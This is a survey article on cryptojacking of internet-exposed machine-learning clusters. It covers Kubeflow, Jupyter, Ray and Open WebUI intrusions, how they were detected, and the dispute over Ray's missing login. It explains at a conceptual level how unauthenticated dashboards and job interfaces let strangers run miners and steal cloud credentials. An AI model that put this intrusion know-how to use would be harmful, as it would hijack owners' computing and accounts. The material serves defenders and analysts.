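# Hijacking of exposed machine-learning clusters for illicit workloads

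## Machine-learning clusters, mining and the terms used to count theft

Some machine-learning clusters accept jobs from anyone who can reach them over the internet. Since at least 2020, criminals have searched for such clusters and run their own programs on them, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker keeps the coins while the owner pays for the electricity or cloud rental. Security researchers call this kind of theft cryptojacking.

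Many of these machines contain accelerators, which are chips for parallel arithmetic. Here they are nearly always Nvidia data-center graphics processors (GPUs) such as the A100 or H100. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) put the rent of one A100 at $3 to $4 an hour in *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for the security firm Oligo. But every such machine also has ordinary processors (CPUs), and much cryptocurrency mining runs better on those. The number of clusters that criminals broke into is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how much accelerator time they took.

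### Software that runs other people's code

A cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that work as one system. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which node should run each program and keeps the programs running. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* divides a cluster into a control plane, which manages the cluster, and worker nodes, which run applications in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and Kubernetes starts containers in units called pods.

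Kubeflow is a set of machine-learning tools that runs on Kubernetes. Its components include notebooks, model training, a central dashboard, and pipelines, which chain containers together so that each does one step of a job. The presence of Kubeflow is only weak evidence that a cluster has accelerators. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk*, a June 2020 account of an early mining campaign, describes machine-learning nodes as often relatively powerful machines that "in some cases include GPUs".

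Jupyter is a server for notebooks, documents that mix code, results and notes. A user types code into a web page, and the server passes it to a kernel, a background process that runs the code and returns the result. People run Jupyter on laptops, but they also use it to access very large machines. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, a 2024 paper on threats to scientific computing, lists the supercomputer Perlmutter and the GPU system Delta among those that rely on Jupyter, and includes mining among the known abuses.

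Ray, also open source, spreads a program over many nodes. A developer can submit a job through a dashboard's programming interface or from a client on their own computer, and Ray schedules the job's parts wherever the cluster has room. In Ray and the other systems, a control interface is any web page or programming interface through which a cluster accepts jobs.

All of this software runs arbitrary code by design, because people who train models write new code every day and nobody could list the permitted programs in advance. Jupyter's developers write, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." Ray's *Security* explains that Ray treats a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) the same way.

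A machine-learning cluster is meant to run users' programs, so its login and the network barrier around it are most of its defence. On an ordinary website, a stranger would first have to find a flaw in the site's software to run a program on the server. Jupyter requires a login token by default, but an owner can turn this off. Once logged in, a Jupyter user can do everything by default, and the developers advise treating access to a terminal or kernel as equivalent to holding all other permissions. Ray's developers warn that anyone who can reach its dashboard, job service or client service can run code on the cluster. Ray does not try to isolate jobs from one another, and it gained a built-in token login only in version 2.52.0, to supplement network isolation rather than replace it. Ray Sandboxes, a library that its developers still class as alpha software, now offers isolation for untrusted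 code.

A stranger who reaches a Kubeflow dashboard can start containers but does not automatically control the systems beneath them. This limit hardly matters to a miner, because mining needs only computing time, not the victim's passwords or files, and even a well-confined container provides plenty of it.

### How mining earns money

A cryptocurrency network pays a reward to whoever adds each new batch of transactions to its shared ledger. Under proof of work, the reward goes to whoever solves a puzzle by trial and error. The mining program, or miner, feeds the transaction data and a changing number into a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. In the classical version set out in Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), an attempt succeeds if the result begins with a required number of zero bits. No known method is better than guessing.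 Each further zero doubles the expected work, so *k* zeros take 2^*k* attempts on average, or about a million for 20 zeros.

The hash rate is the number of attempts per second. A lone machine with a modest hash rate could wait years for a reward, so most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the earnings. The pool pays into a wallet, identified by an address that need not reveal its owner's name. Ravencoin's *Mining Pools*, a guide for ordinary users of the coin, lists the wallet as the first step and the pool as the next.

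The configuration of the miner on a victim's machine must specify where to send its work and which wallet to credit. Researchers who recover that configuration can often look up the wallet on the pool's public pages and see its hash rate and payments. Lumelsky and Elbaz found regular payouts this way. Such payouts are good evidence that someone was earning money but weak evidence about any particular victim, since one wallet can collect from hundreds of machines and the pool's operators do not know who owns them.

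### Why the coin matters

Monero, the coin that appears most often in these attacks, uses a proof of work called RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated, memory-intensive programs. CPUs handle such varied work well, but GPUs get their speed from performing the same step on thousands of numbers at once, which random programs rarely allow. RandomX's designers chose to favor CPUs, reasoning that far more people own one and could therefore take part.

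A desktop CPU can mine Monero much faster than even a fast graphics card. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* lists about 22,000 hashes per second for the Ryzen 9 5950X, a desktop CPU, and about 5,500 for Nvidia's RTX 4090. These are rough figures for consumer parts from a mining-calculator site, so they show the direction and order of magnitude of the gap but don't measure an A100's performance. Specialized Monero hardware has also appeared, such as the Bitmain Antminer X9 discussed in *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero*, but it doesn't make GPUs any better at mining Monero.

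Ethereum was the main coin mined on GPUs until September 15, 2022, when it moved to proof of stake, under which participants deposit coins instead of using computing time, and mining it ended. Some of its miners moved their hardware to smaller coins such as Ravencoin, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Ethereum merge shifts cryptocurrency to proof-of-stake, essentially ending its GPU mining*. Ravencoin's algorithm, KAWPOW, and the one used by another coin, Zano, both derive from ProgPoW, which Ethereum's *EIP-1057* describes as designed to use almost all parts of a commodity GPU. Zano's developers say that only graphics cards can mine it.

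A hijacked GPU machine may lose only CPU time. This is the more likely outcome if the attacker mines Monero, which CPUs mine more effectively than GPUs. Zano mining almost certainly uses the GPUs.

An investigator needs to know which algorithm a mining program was running, and preferably what the GPU was doing at the time, because the program's name alone does not show whether it used the GPU. XMRig, an open-source miner found in several of these campaigns, is best known for Monero, but its entry in GitHub's *Monero* listing describes a "unified CPU/GPU miner" that handles KAWPOW as well as RandomX.

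*New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) most clearly distinguishes CPU mining from GPU mining. It describes attackers who started at least two pods on each cluster they entered, one running XMRig on the CPUs and the other running Ethminer, an Ethereum miner, on the GPUs. Before that, they ran a container to list the hardware. The attackers almost certainly wanted the GPUs for mining, but Weizman did not report how many they found or how long they ran them.

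### From an open port to a stolen accelerator-hour

Writers on the subject move easily from calling a cluster "exposed" to calling it "compromised" to putting a sum of money on the theft. This sequence involves six different claims, and each needs its own proof.

| Claim | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The control interface answers requests from the public internet | An internet-wide scan |
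| Exploitable | It is exposed, real (not a decoy) and willing to run a stranger's job | A harmless test job that runs, plus some reason to rule out a decoy |
| Compromised | It has run an attacker's code | Job history, system logs or the attacker's container |
| Mining | The attacker's code includes a working miner | A running miner, or work that a pool accepted from it |
| Mining on the accelerator | The miner's calculations run on the GPU | GPU readings tied to the miner, or a coin that only GPUs can mine |
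| Accelerator-hours diverted | The number of accelerators doing the attacker's work, times the hours they did it | GPU readings or logs for the whole period |

A diverted accelerator-hour is one hour in which one accelerator did an attacker's work. List-price value is what the hijacked machines would cost to rent at public prices, whether or not the attacker used them fully. Suppose an attacker holds ten nodes with eight accelerators each for 100 hours. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the list-price value is $24,000, but if the miner ran only on the CPUs, no accelerator-hours were diverted. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will probably assume that 8,000 hours of GPU time were stolen.

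Most addresses that answer a scan are of no use to attackers. In the campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz named ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers sent a trivial job whose only effect was to contact a server they were watching. If a machine made contact, the attackers knew it would run their code.

A server that answers such a test may still be a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers set up to attract and record attacks. A good honeypot may also accept a miner, and its logs would then look just like a victim's. But its operators lose only what they meant to offer, so under these definitions the machine drops out at "exploitable", however long the miner runs. It belongs in a count of attacks but not of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the exposed Ray servers in their scans were honeypots but don't estimate how many, so the total number of exposed servers is at best an upper limit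 on the number of potential victims.

A GPU node that mines Monero is more awkward, because the machine is real and the theft is too. Lumelsky and Elbaz found XMRig on machines with A100s, working for a Monero pool. Programs on these machines held 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard reported GPU load of 0%, and the two researchers inferred that a miner was using the GPUs and hiding the fact. That could be right. It is also what one would see if XMRig were running on the CPUs, where RandomX works best, while the owner's own model sat idle in GPU memory. The evidence puts such a machine in the "mining" row and leaves the next row open. (The owner's accelerators may still suffer, since a training job slows down when the CPUs that feed it data are busy. That is accelerator time lost, but the attacker did not get it.)

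GPU telemetry, which is software-reported data on a GPU's load, memory, temperature and power, could show which of the two explanations is correct. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) presents a detector that relies partly on how far a GPU's load strays from its average, which makes sense for a program that repeats one calculation without pause. However, the prototype was for Windows, and a long training run can also hold a GPU at a steady load. Power and load readings matched to a particular process would be stronger evidence than the pattern of the load over time.

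Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers held their usage to about 60% to avoid notice. Multiplying a cluster's accelerators by 0.6 is not a sound way to calculate the loss, because the line of code they reproduce requests 60% of the number of CPUs, not accelerators, and a request to a scheduler does not measure load. The same report describes several compromised clusters running at 99% CPU use. Even a true 60% limit on accelerators would be ambiguous. With ten accelerators, an attacker could run six at full load, which diverts six accelerator-hours every hour, or all ten at 60% load, which diverts ten under the definition used here.

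### Who sees what

Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection. A security vendor such as Oligo can scan the internet, read the job histories on open dashboards, and study the attackers' code. These sources show what attackers submitted and often whether it ran, but from outside a cluster the vendor sees only the GPU information that the dashboard displays. Vendors also have a commercial reason to lead with the largest number available, usually the one in the "exposed" row, though this doesn't make the logs less genuine.

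Cloud providers can compare activity across their customers' clusters. In 2020 Microsoft was monitoring thousands of Kubernetes clusters on its Azure service when it noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of them. Its researchers found that the image contained XMRig. Most of the affected clusters ran Kubeflow, so the researchers inferred that the attackers had got in through it. The following year Weizman, also at Microsoft, saw malicious pods start on various clusters at the same moment, which suggested that the attackers had listed their targets beforehand. Hardly anyone outside a cloud company could have spotted either pattern. But a provider can see only its own service, neither account reports accelerator-hours, and Microsoft also sells security products.

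Operators of honeypots, or decoy machines, get the most complete record of how an attack begins, because they control the machine and nobody else has a reason to use it. But not every visitor is an attacker. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that put decoy language-model servers on the internet, recorded explicit exploitation attempts as well as read-only probing that could equally have come from research scanners such as Shodan and Censys. A honeypot also can't show how many real clusters were compromised by the same attack. It can't measure dwell time, the time from an attacker's first access to its detection by the victim or by someone who tells the victim, because the operator is watching from the start.

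Cluster owners are best placed to count diverted accelerator-hours because they have the GPU telemetry, logs and bills, but they have to notice the intrusion first. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting miners in Linux clouds, describes administrators searching by hand through large numbers of machines, each running many harmless processes. Network monitoring is also difficult for Jupyter. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* points out that its encrypted traffic is hard to interpret even with advanced monitoring tools.

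## Access through exposed Kubernetes dashboards and Jupyter notebooks

In January 2018, researchers at RedLock, a cloud security start-up, found credentials for an Amazon cloud account on the open internet and traced them to Tesla. The credentials were in a Kubernetes console, a web page for managing a cluster, which had no password. Someone else was already using the console to mine cryptocurrency, as Hackett reported in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2018).

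The accounts differ on how the mining ran. RedLock's chief executive told Hackett that someone had "launched instances", which on Amazon's service means renting whole machines. According to RedLock's own report, quoted in PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment*, the mining ran inside one of Tesla's Kubernetes pods. A pod would have used capacity Tesla was already paying for, while new machines would have added to its bill.

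The attackers took some care to stay hidden. According to the trade publication TechTarget, they ran a private mining pool instead of joining a public one, put its address behind the content-delivery network Cloudflare and used an unusual port. RedLock also saw only modest CPU usage on the console and inferred that the attackers had throttled the miner on purpose. That is plausible, though a small miner would produce the same reading. The private pool left no public page on which to look up a wallet's earnings, and RedLock could not tell which coin the attackers had mined, how much they had made or how long they had been inside. (Hackett gives the name of the mining software as Stratum, but Stratum is the protocol by which miners and pools exchange work, so it doesn't identify the coin.)

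Tesla fixed the vulnerability about two business days after RedLock's warning, though that interval measures Tesla's response time, not how long the attackers had access. None of the three accounts describes the cluster as a machine-learning system or mentions a GPU, so the case mainly shows how attackers can get in. The mistake was not rare, as RedLock had found hundreds of Kubernetes consoles without passwords less than a year earlier. It had also found similar mining at the insurer Aviva and the digital-security company Gemalto.

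### How Kubeflow's dashboard became public

By default, Kubeflow's dashboard is reachable only from inside the cluster, through a gateway that belongs to Istio, a networking layer for Kubernetes. To open the dashboard on a laptop, a user has to set up a tunnel through the Kubernetes API server, which receives all instructions to the cluster. The API server normally checks the user's identity, so a stranger can't set up the tunnel.

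Some users avoided the tunnel to the Kubeflow dashboard by changing the gateway's service type to "load balancer". Microsoft's researchers believe they did this for convenience. On a cloud service, this setting gives the gateway a public address and forwards traffic sent there to the dashboard. Kubeflow can require a login, for instance through a company's identity provider, but the owner has to configure it. Without a login, anyone who finds the address can do what the owner can do in the dashboard.

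Microsoft demonstrated two ways to start a container from the dashboard. A visitor can create a Jupyter server in Kubeflow from a custom image, the package from which Kubernetes builds the container. The image doesn't have to contain Jupyter, so it can contain a miner instead. The visitor can also open a genuine notebook, new or existing, and run Python in it. The notebook's container has a service account, an identity that programs use to give Kubernetes instructions. By default, that account can start more containers in its own namespace, a named division of the cluster, so a short Python script can launch the miner.

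These were demonstrations of what an attacker could do. In its summary of the April 2020 campaign, Microsoft attributes the miner's deployment to the service account, which would mean the attackers used the notebook route, but it doesn't show the evidence. Their entry through Kubeflow is also an inference, though a good one, since much of the activity was in a namespace called "anonymous", the name Kubeflow suggests to first-time users.

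The suspicious image was deployed to tens of clusters, not the thousands that Threatpost reported. The "thousands" in Microsoft's post refers to the clusters that its security service monitors. Threatpost also named Monero as the cryptocurrency being mined, which is likely but unconfirmed, since Microsoft mentions only XMRig.

### TensorFlow images and the GPU miner of 2021

After the 2020 campaign, Microsoft advised owners to search their clusters for the attackers' image by name and to let only trusted images run. The attackers of late May 2021 would have passed both checks. According to Weizman, they used official images of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, from TensorFlow's own account on the public image store Docker Hub. These images look very ordinary on a Kubeflow cluster, and Microsoft's researchers saw the mining only when they read the containers' start-up instructions.

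The attackers started these containers through Kubeflow Pipelines, which lets users choose the image for each step of a pipeline and what the step does. Kubeflow therefore runs a pipeline of miners the same way it runs any other.

One of the two images was the TensorFlow variant with GPU support. It lets programs use CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs, so an attacker doesn't have to install CUDA. The attackers ran Ethminer, the GPU miner, in this container.

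The attackers in this case set up a container specifically for GPU mining. Such evidence is rare, since most reports of mining on machine-learning clusters rest on the presence of XMRig. Little other than GPU telemetry could show more clearly what the attackers were after.

The use of Ethminer suggests that the attackers intended to mine on GPUs. But they deployed both miners to every cluster they attacked, so Ethminer may well have failed on clusters without GPUs. Weizman's post doesn't give the number of GPUs or clusters, or identify a wallet. The attack was still spreading to new clusters when the post appeared on June 8, 2021.

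*SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a newer and more direct case, in which miners came in through an exposed Ray job agent and brought an altered version of Nvidia's monitoring library. Hiding GPU activity would make little sense unless the GPUs were in use.

### How many Kubernetes servers are really open

In *Container Orchestration Honeypot* (2023), Spahn, Hanke and colleagues measured how common open clusters are, which vendor case reports don't show, and then built decoys to match what they found. They worked at universities and a public research center, so they had no security product to sell.

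Spahn and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 615,474 hosts with a Kubernetes API server. They then queried these and other hosts directly and could confirm only 612 API servers as open. Their paper also cites an earlier scan that found over 380,000 Kubernetes APIs "without any access controls". The two scans probably defined "open" differently, with Spahn and colleagues using the stricter test, since changes over time can hardly explain a gap that large. They generally counted a server as open only if it returned the expected content without asking for a login.

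The paper also reports 17,031 hosts with an open kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that runs on each node. This number, too, is easy to misread, because the paper connects it with a read-only port that lists a node's pods and their settings. A miner can't run work through that port, but the exposure is still serious because the settings often included passwords and keys.

The owners do not seem to have exposed these systems deliberately. The team tried to reach the owners of 775 addresses, which led to 24 email conversations, and nobody who answered its follow-up questions had exposed the cluster on purpose. The replies were few, but it is easy to expose a cluster by accident. On Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, other software can change the machine's network rules in a way that the recommended firewall tool doesn't show, so an administrator may believe a port is closed when it is open to everyone.

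The team built the decoys by installing real software on 25 virtual machines, and put them online on March 21, 2022. The first attackers arrived within minutes. Over 94 days the team recorded 191 attacks, of which 142 targeted Docker, the most widely used program for running containers, and 34 targeted Kubernetes. Intruders at the Kubernetes API server explored the cluster, requested certificates that would give them lasting administrator rights, and created pods or daemonsets. A daemonset puts a copy of a pod on every node, so it is a convenient way to mine on a whole cluster at once. Apart from one failed attempt to set up a proxy, the containers they started this way only mined Monero.

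According to the paper, these counts are too low because the team blocked repeated attacks so that others could get in, and because several attackers working by hand appear to have noticed that the machines were virtual and left. Argo Workflows, the engine beneath Kubeflow's pipelines, was scanned but not broken into, although attackers had abused Kubeflow's pipelines only a year before.

### How a notebook loses its login

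When a Jupyter server starts, it generates a long random token and prints it, usually as part of a link. A browser must present this token, or a password chosen by the owner, before the server will open a notebook or terminal. By default, the server also accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A stranger can therefore normally get in only if the owner has made the server reachable from outside and switched off the login, most simply by setting the token to an empty value. Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* on the 2023 Silentbob campaign warns against this setting.

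Some people deliberately expose Jupyter notebooks to the internet. In Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, Matt Muir of Cado Security, a firm that investigates cloud intrusions, gave the example of a lecturer who wants students to run an algorithm from anywhere. He added that the exposure is more often a mistake.

The design of AI server software makes it easier to expose a server by mistake. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoys for AI servers, reports that developers of this software tend to assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Its example is Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but its documented multi-user setup opens it to the whole network. A Jupyter owner who wants to share a notebook takes much the same step.

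The owner has to correct insecure settings such as an empty token, because they aren't software flaws in the usual sense and no update will fix them. By contrast, The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that attackers entered Marimo, another notebook program, in 2026 through a programming error, which a developer can fix for everyone.

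Few Jupyter servers seem to be open without a login at any one time. Aqua Security's *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools* found 10,000 notebook servers on Shodan, of which 70 (0.7%) let visitors in without a login. In another search, Aqua counted about 200 and said some of them would be honeypots. Attackers target the open servers heavily, however. Aqua also found more than 70 exposed installations of JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, most of which required no login and already had malware on them. In 2023 it looked at 51 more, and every one had suffered an attack or a recent attempt.

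A search engine's snapshot misses servers that are exposed for only a few hours, so the number exposed over a year must be higher, perhaps much higher. Aqua doesn't report what hardware any of the servers had.

### What attackers did on decoy notebooks

Nearly everything known about what attackers do after breaking into Jupyter comes from decoys, which show attempts and methods but don't prove that real servers were compromised. Neither Aqua nor Cado describes a decoy with a GPU, and an attacker who finds only CPUs has no reason to start a GPU miner. The lack of GPU miners in the decoy logs is therefore weak evidence about what happens on a server with A100 GPUs.

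Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* describes an attack on a decoy that Aqua had built to resemble a company's working environment, with actual notebooks and raw data files. The attacker opened the exposed server, downloaded encryption tools and pasted in a Python script that encrypts every file under a chosen folder and then deletes itself. The attack stopped before it could do more damage, so the researchers finished it in their own laboratory to see what it would have done. No ransom note appeared. Aqua assumed that the attacker was either experimenting or had run out of time before the decoy shut down.

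This case has a weak link to mining. Before the attack, the intruder tested the server by downloading a small text file that Aqua had seen in many mining attacks on Jupyter. The same person may have carried out those attacks and been trying another way to make money from exposed servers, or several attackers may have copied the file from one another.

Most attackers who got into Aqua's Jupyter decoys added a user or a login key so they could return, then started a cryptocurrency miner. Some did everything by hand, while others used scripts that first killed any rival's miner and then collected the machine's passwords and cloud keys.

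The best record of a single visitor is Bill (2023), in *Qubitstrike*, a report for Cado. Cado's decoy was of the high-interaction kind, meaning a real Jupyter server that an intruder could use fully, and it contained bait: credentials for cloud services that would raise an alarm if anyone tried them. Someone with a Tunisian internet address opened Jupyter's terminal and entered a handful of commands over 195 seconds. The pace suggested a person at a keyboard. (Dark Reading gives the 195 seconds as the time it took to compromise the machine. It is the span from the first command to the last, and has no bearing on dwell time.)

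This intruder first checked what CPU the machine had, then tried to get administrator rights, looked at the files and ran a script. The script installed the XMRig miner with a limit of 90% of the CPU, hid it with a rootkit, killed competing miners and searched for credentials. It also tried to spread to other machines that the server had connected to. It sent its operator a short description of each new machine, which included the number of CPUs but nothing about GPUs. These details point to ordinary CPU mining.

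The stolen credentials may have been worth more than the mining. The attacker tried to use the Amazon keys shortly after stealing them, then stopped, probably after realizing they were bait. With real keys, an intruder can rent new machines, including GPUs, at the victim's expense, so the damage is not limited to the hardware behind the notebook.

Aqua Security's *Stopping Sobolan Malware with Aqua Runtime Protection*, which is partly an advertisement, describes an attack from January 2025. The attacker entered a JupyterLab server without a login and unpacked an archive of 13 files, including several miners. One script checked the machine every 15 seconds and killed any process that used more than three CPU cores' worth of time, except the attacker's main miner. On a working server, that could include the owner's training run or data preparation. The owner would then lose far more computing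 than the attacker gained, and a measure of diverted computing time would not include the extra loss.

The Sobolan attacker also planted a fake login prompt that appeared whenever someone opened a terminal and shut out anyone who didn't know the attacker's password. Because jobs were failing and the terminal was locked, an owner who used the machine daily would probably have noticed the intrusion within a day.

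In March 2025 Cado, by then part of the security company Darktrace, reported another campaign seen on its Jupyter decoys. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes an attack that tried a Windows installer first and switched to Linux if that failed. Both paths led to an encrypted file containing a miner for nine coins: Monero, Sumokoin, ArQma, Graft, Ravencoin, Wownero, Zephyr, Townforge and YadaCoin.

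The program could mine nine coins, and the attackers had set it up to pay them in at least one. Gould gives only one wallet for the campaign, which has the format of a Monero address, and doesn't mention GPU use. The list of coins includes Ravencoin, which is mined on GPUs, but this is probably weak evidence that the attackers used GPUs, because mining programs often support more coins than their operators use.

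### Silentbob and a look at the attackers' own channel

Aqua's evidence that the Silentbob campaign of 2023 attacked Jupyter was indirect, though the campaign often appears in lists of such attacks. In June, the attackers hit a decoy Docker server that Aqua had left exposed and used it to run a container that searched the internet for open JupyterLab servers and sent their addresses back to the attackers. Aqua's JupyterLab decoys showed no trace of the campaign.

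The researchers therefore examined the 51 exposed JupyterLab servers on Shodan. On one, they watched live as an intruder scanned for Docker servers in an address range close to the one that the campaign's control server was distributing. This was a reasonable match, and they found similar activity on other hosts.

Aqua Security's second report, *TeamTNT Reemerged with New Aggressive Cloud Campaign*, provides better evidence of victims than a decoy could. Each infected machine ran a backdoor called Tsunami, which joined a chat channel to receive orders. The researchers got into the attackers' control server, watched this channel, and saw 196 different infected hosts in seven days.

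Those 196 hosts can't all be assumed to be Jupyter victims, because the campaign also attacked Docker, Kubernetes, Redis databases, Hadoop clusters and remote-login services, and Aqua does not break the number down. Some may be other people's honeypots. A machine's presence in the channel shows that it was compromised with the backdoor, but the miner was a separate program in the attackers' toolkit, and Aqua does not say how many hosts ran it. There is also no GPU count.

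The report's rates are also loose. Aqua turns 196 hosts in a week into about 1.3 new victims an hour, and elsewhere gives a minimum of two. The division comes to 1.2, and that only if none of the machines had been infected before the week began. Aqua's estimate of the scanning speed was much further off. From the speed of the tools, the researchers calculated that the botnet reached every internet address about once every 30 seconds. Then they checked a decoy, which had recorded 440 scans in two weeks, or 1.3 an hour. The calculation had been too high by a factor of about 90. (Aqua published both figures, to its credit.)

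Aqua attributes the campaign to either TeamTNT, a criminal group known for mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud servers, or a very good imitator. Spahn and colleagues note that TeamTNT released its tools when it announced that it was disbanding and that many others now use them, which makes an imitator plausible.

### A chat tool that mined on two kinds of chip

In 2025 the security company Sysdig found a mining attack on a customer's machine, which is better evidence than an attack on a decoy. The machine ran Open WebUI, a program that gives users a chat page for language models they host themselves. Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* calls it a "training system" but does not say whether it was used to train models or people. Someone had accidentally put it on the internet with administrator rights and no login.

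Open WebUI lets an administrator add tools, which are pieces of Python code that a language model can call. The attacker uploaded a tool with malicious code at the end, and Open WebUI ran it. As with exposed Jupyter notebooks, a feature meant to run the owner's code was open to everybody. Sysdig judged from the style that a language model had written much of the code.

On Linux the code installed two miners. XMRig mined Monero, and T-Rex, a miner for Nvidia GPUs, was set to mine for a Ravencoin pool using the KAWPOW algorithm. The Kubeflow attack of 2021 paired the same two kinds of miner, but its GPU miner mined Ethereum, which could still be mined at the time. The code also sent the attacker the output of Nvidia's status program, which lists a machine's GPUs with their memory and current load, so the attacker had an inventory of every GPU the campaign reached. Sysdig doesn't publish the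 output from the victim's machine, so it is not known whether that machine had a GPU worth mining on.

The Ravencoin wallet held about $700 when Sysdig checked it, but the attacker could have moved earlier earnings out. The wallet may also have received earnings from many other machines. Estimating GPU time from the balance would require the coin's price and the mining difficulty over an unknown period. The Monero wallet's balance is unknown because Monero keeps balances private.

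Sysdig found more than 17,000 Open WebUI servers on Shodan but said it did not know how many were misconfigured. Attackers have since turned to this kind of software in larger numbers. Markovic (2026) reports in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* that most of the infected machines ran AI tools such as Ollama and LiteLLM. Ollama often runs on a machine with a GPU, but LiteLLM mainly passes requests to models that run elsewhere, and a server that does only that doesn't need a GPU.

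## Ray's missing login and the dispute over it

Unlike Jupyter, Ray had no login until November 2025, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard could run programs on it. Anyscale, the company that originally developed Ray, held that Ray was meant to work this way, while its critics called the missing login a critical flaw. Both ShadowRay campaigns got in this way while the argument went on. (The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project, according to Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*.)

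### What the Jobs interface accepts

Ray runs its Jobs service alongside the dashboard on the head node, the machine that coordinates the cluster, using port 8265 by default. A client sends the service a short web request containing a command to run. The request can also specify the files and packages the job needs, and how many CPUs and GPUs Ray should reserve for it. Ray replies with an identifier that the client can use to fetch the job's output.

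Bishop Fox (2023), a security-testing firm, showed how easily a stranger could exploit Ray's missing login. Its researchers sent a Ray server one request, without credentials, instructing it to read the machine's list of user accounts. A second request returned the list. The researchers asked for one CPU and no GPUs, but an attacker can request any number of either.

The command starts on a single node, but it can launch a Python program that connects to the running cluster and submits tasks. Ray places these tasks on any node with room, just as it would for the owner, so an intruder doesn't have to find a separate way into each machine, as they would with ordinary servers. This is why Bishop Fox concluded that an attacker could get operating-system access to every node.

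The damage may spread beyond the cluster's own machines. In a typical Amazon installation, Ray's nodes have full permissions for Amazon's machine-rental and storage services by default. Bishop Fox's researchers obtained a node's credentials, used them to change the start-up settings of an existing machine, and gained administrator control of that machine. They got the credentials through a separate bug that Anyscale has since fixed, but a job running on the node could also request them. An attacker could use the same permissions to rent more machines, so the owner could lose more accelerator time than the cluster itself can provide.

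Like Jobs, Ray Client, which developers use for interactive work, also accepted code without a login, on port 10001. The researcher Bryce Bearchell reported a similar problem in another interface on port 52365. An owner who closes only the dashboard's port may leave these two open.

### How the dashboard gets onto the internet

Ray's dashboard normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. This suits a laptop, but a developer whose cluster is in a data center has to set up an encrypted tunnel to see the dashboard. A deployment template can remove that step by making the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network interfaces, a setting written as 0.0.0.0. *PT-2026-21334 · Anyscale · Ray*, an entry in the security firm Positive Technologies' database of flaws, mentions people choosing this setting for remote access and notes that it increases the risk.

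The setting exposes a cluster to the internet only if the machine also has a public address and no firewall blocks the port. On Kubernetes, pods usually have private addresses, so someone must also publish the dashboard, much as Kubeflow users did with their load balancers. A template's author may choose the setting and the cluster's owner may make the dashboard reachable, each unaware of the other's choice, so a cluster can be open to everyone without anyone having decided that it should be.

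### Anyscale's case for leaving the login out

The missing login is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. Bishop Fox reported it to Anyscale on August 28, 2023, and the catalog entry appeared three months later. Anyscale replied within two days in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the five reported problems, but it considered the fifth, the missing login, neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

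Anyscale started from the undisputed fact that Ray exists to run arbitrary code on remote machines. It reasoned that a bug letting dashboard visitors run code gives them no new power, because they could already ask Ray to run the same code. It concluded that Ray's security boundary must lie outside the cluster, in the network around it. Ray's documentation told owners to keep untrusted machines away, so in Anyscale's view an owner who exposed a cluster to the internet had made a mistake. After Oligo brought it evidence of attacks, Anyscale still held this view in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), which called the affected clusters "misconfigured".

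A login could still serve as a second barrier. Anyscale did not add one because it thought users might rely on it too much and neglect network security.

Ray eventually added a login that uses a token, a shared secret that every node and client must present. According to Ray's token guide, the token never expires and is sent as readable text over unencrypted connections. An owner who opened a cluster to the internet because it had this login could be less secure than one who had no login but a good firewall. Bishop Fox advised owners to put Ray on an isolated network or to reach the dashboard through a proxy that requires a login.

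A platform can also isolate Ray clusters without relying on each developer's diligence. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes network restrictions that its machine-learning platform, OpenShift AI 3.0, applies to Ray clusters by default. Anyscale's division of labor, in which specialists secure the network and developers run their code, works well in a company with a platform like that. It works much less well for a researcher who rents a few GPU machines and has to do both jobs.

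### The case for calling it a flaw

A program built to run code can still restrict whose code it runs. Jupyter has the same purpose and asks for a token by default. Ray can evidently work with a login too, since Anyscale required authentication on the Ray clusters it hosted for customers, as it pointed out in 2024.

The critics also objected to blaming the user. Bishop Fox stressed that Ray enforced no authentication by default. Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which machines identify themselves with certificates, but even then an owner couldn't give someone limited rights, such as permission only to view the dashboard. Oligo added that Ray's defaults and deployment guides led people to expose it. If a guide makes the dashboard listen on all interfaces, a user who follows the instructions has already taken a step towards exposing it.

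The timing of the warnings also weakens Anyscale's position. Bishop Fox says Anyscale updated the documentation after the disclosure to warn about exposing Ray services without further controls. People who had set up clusters earlier may never have seen it.

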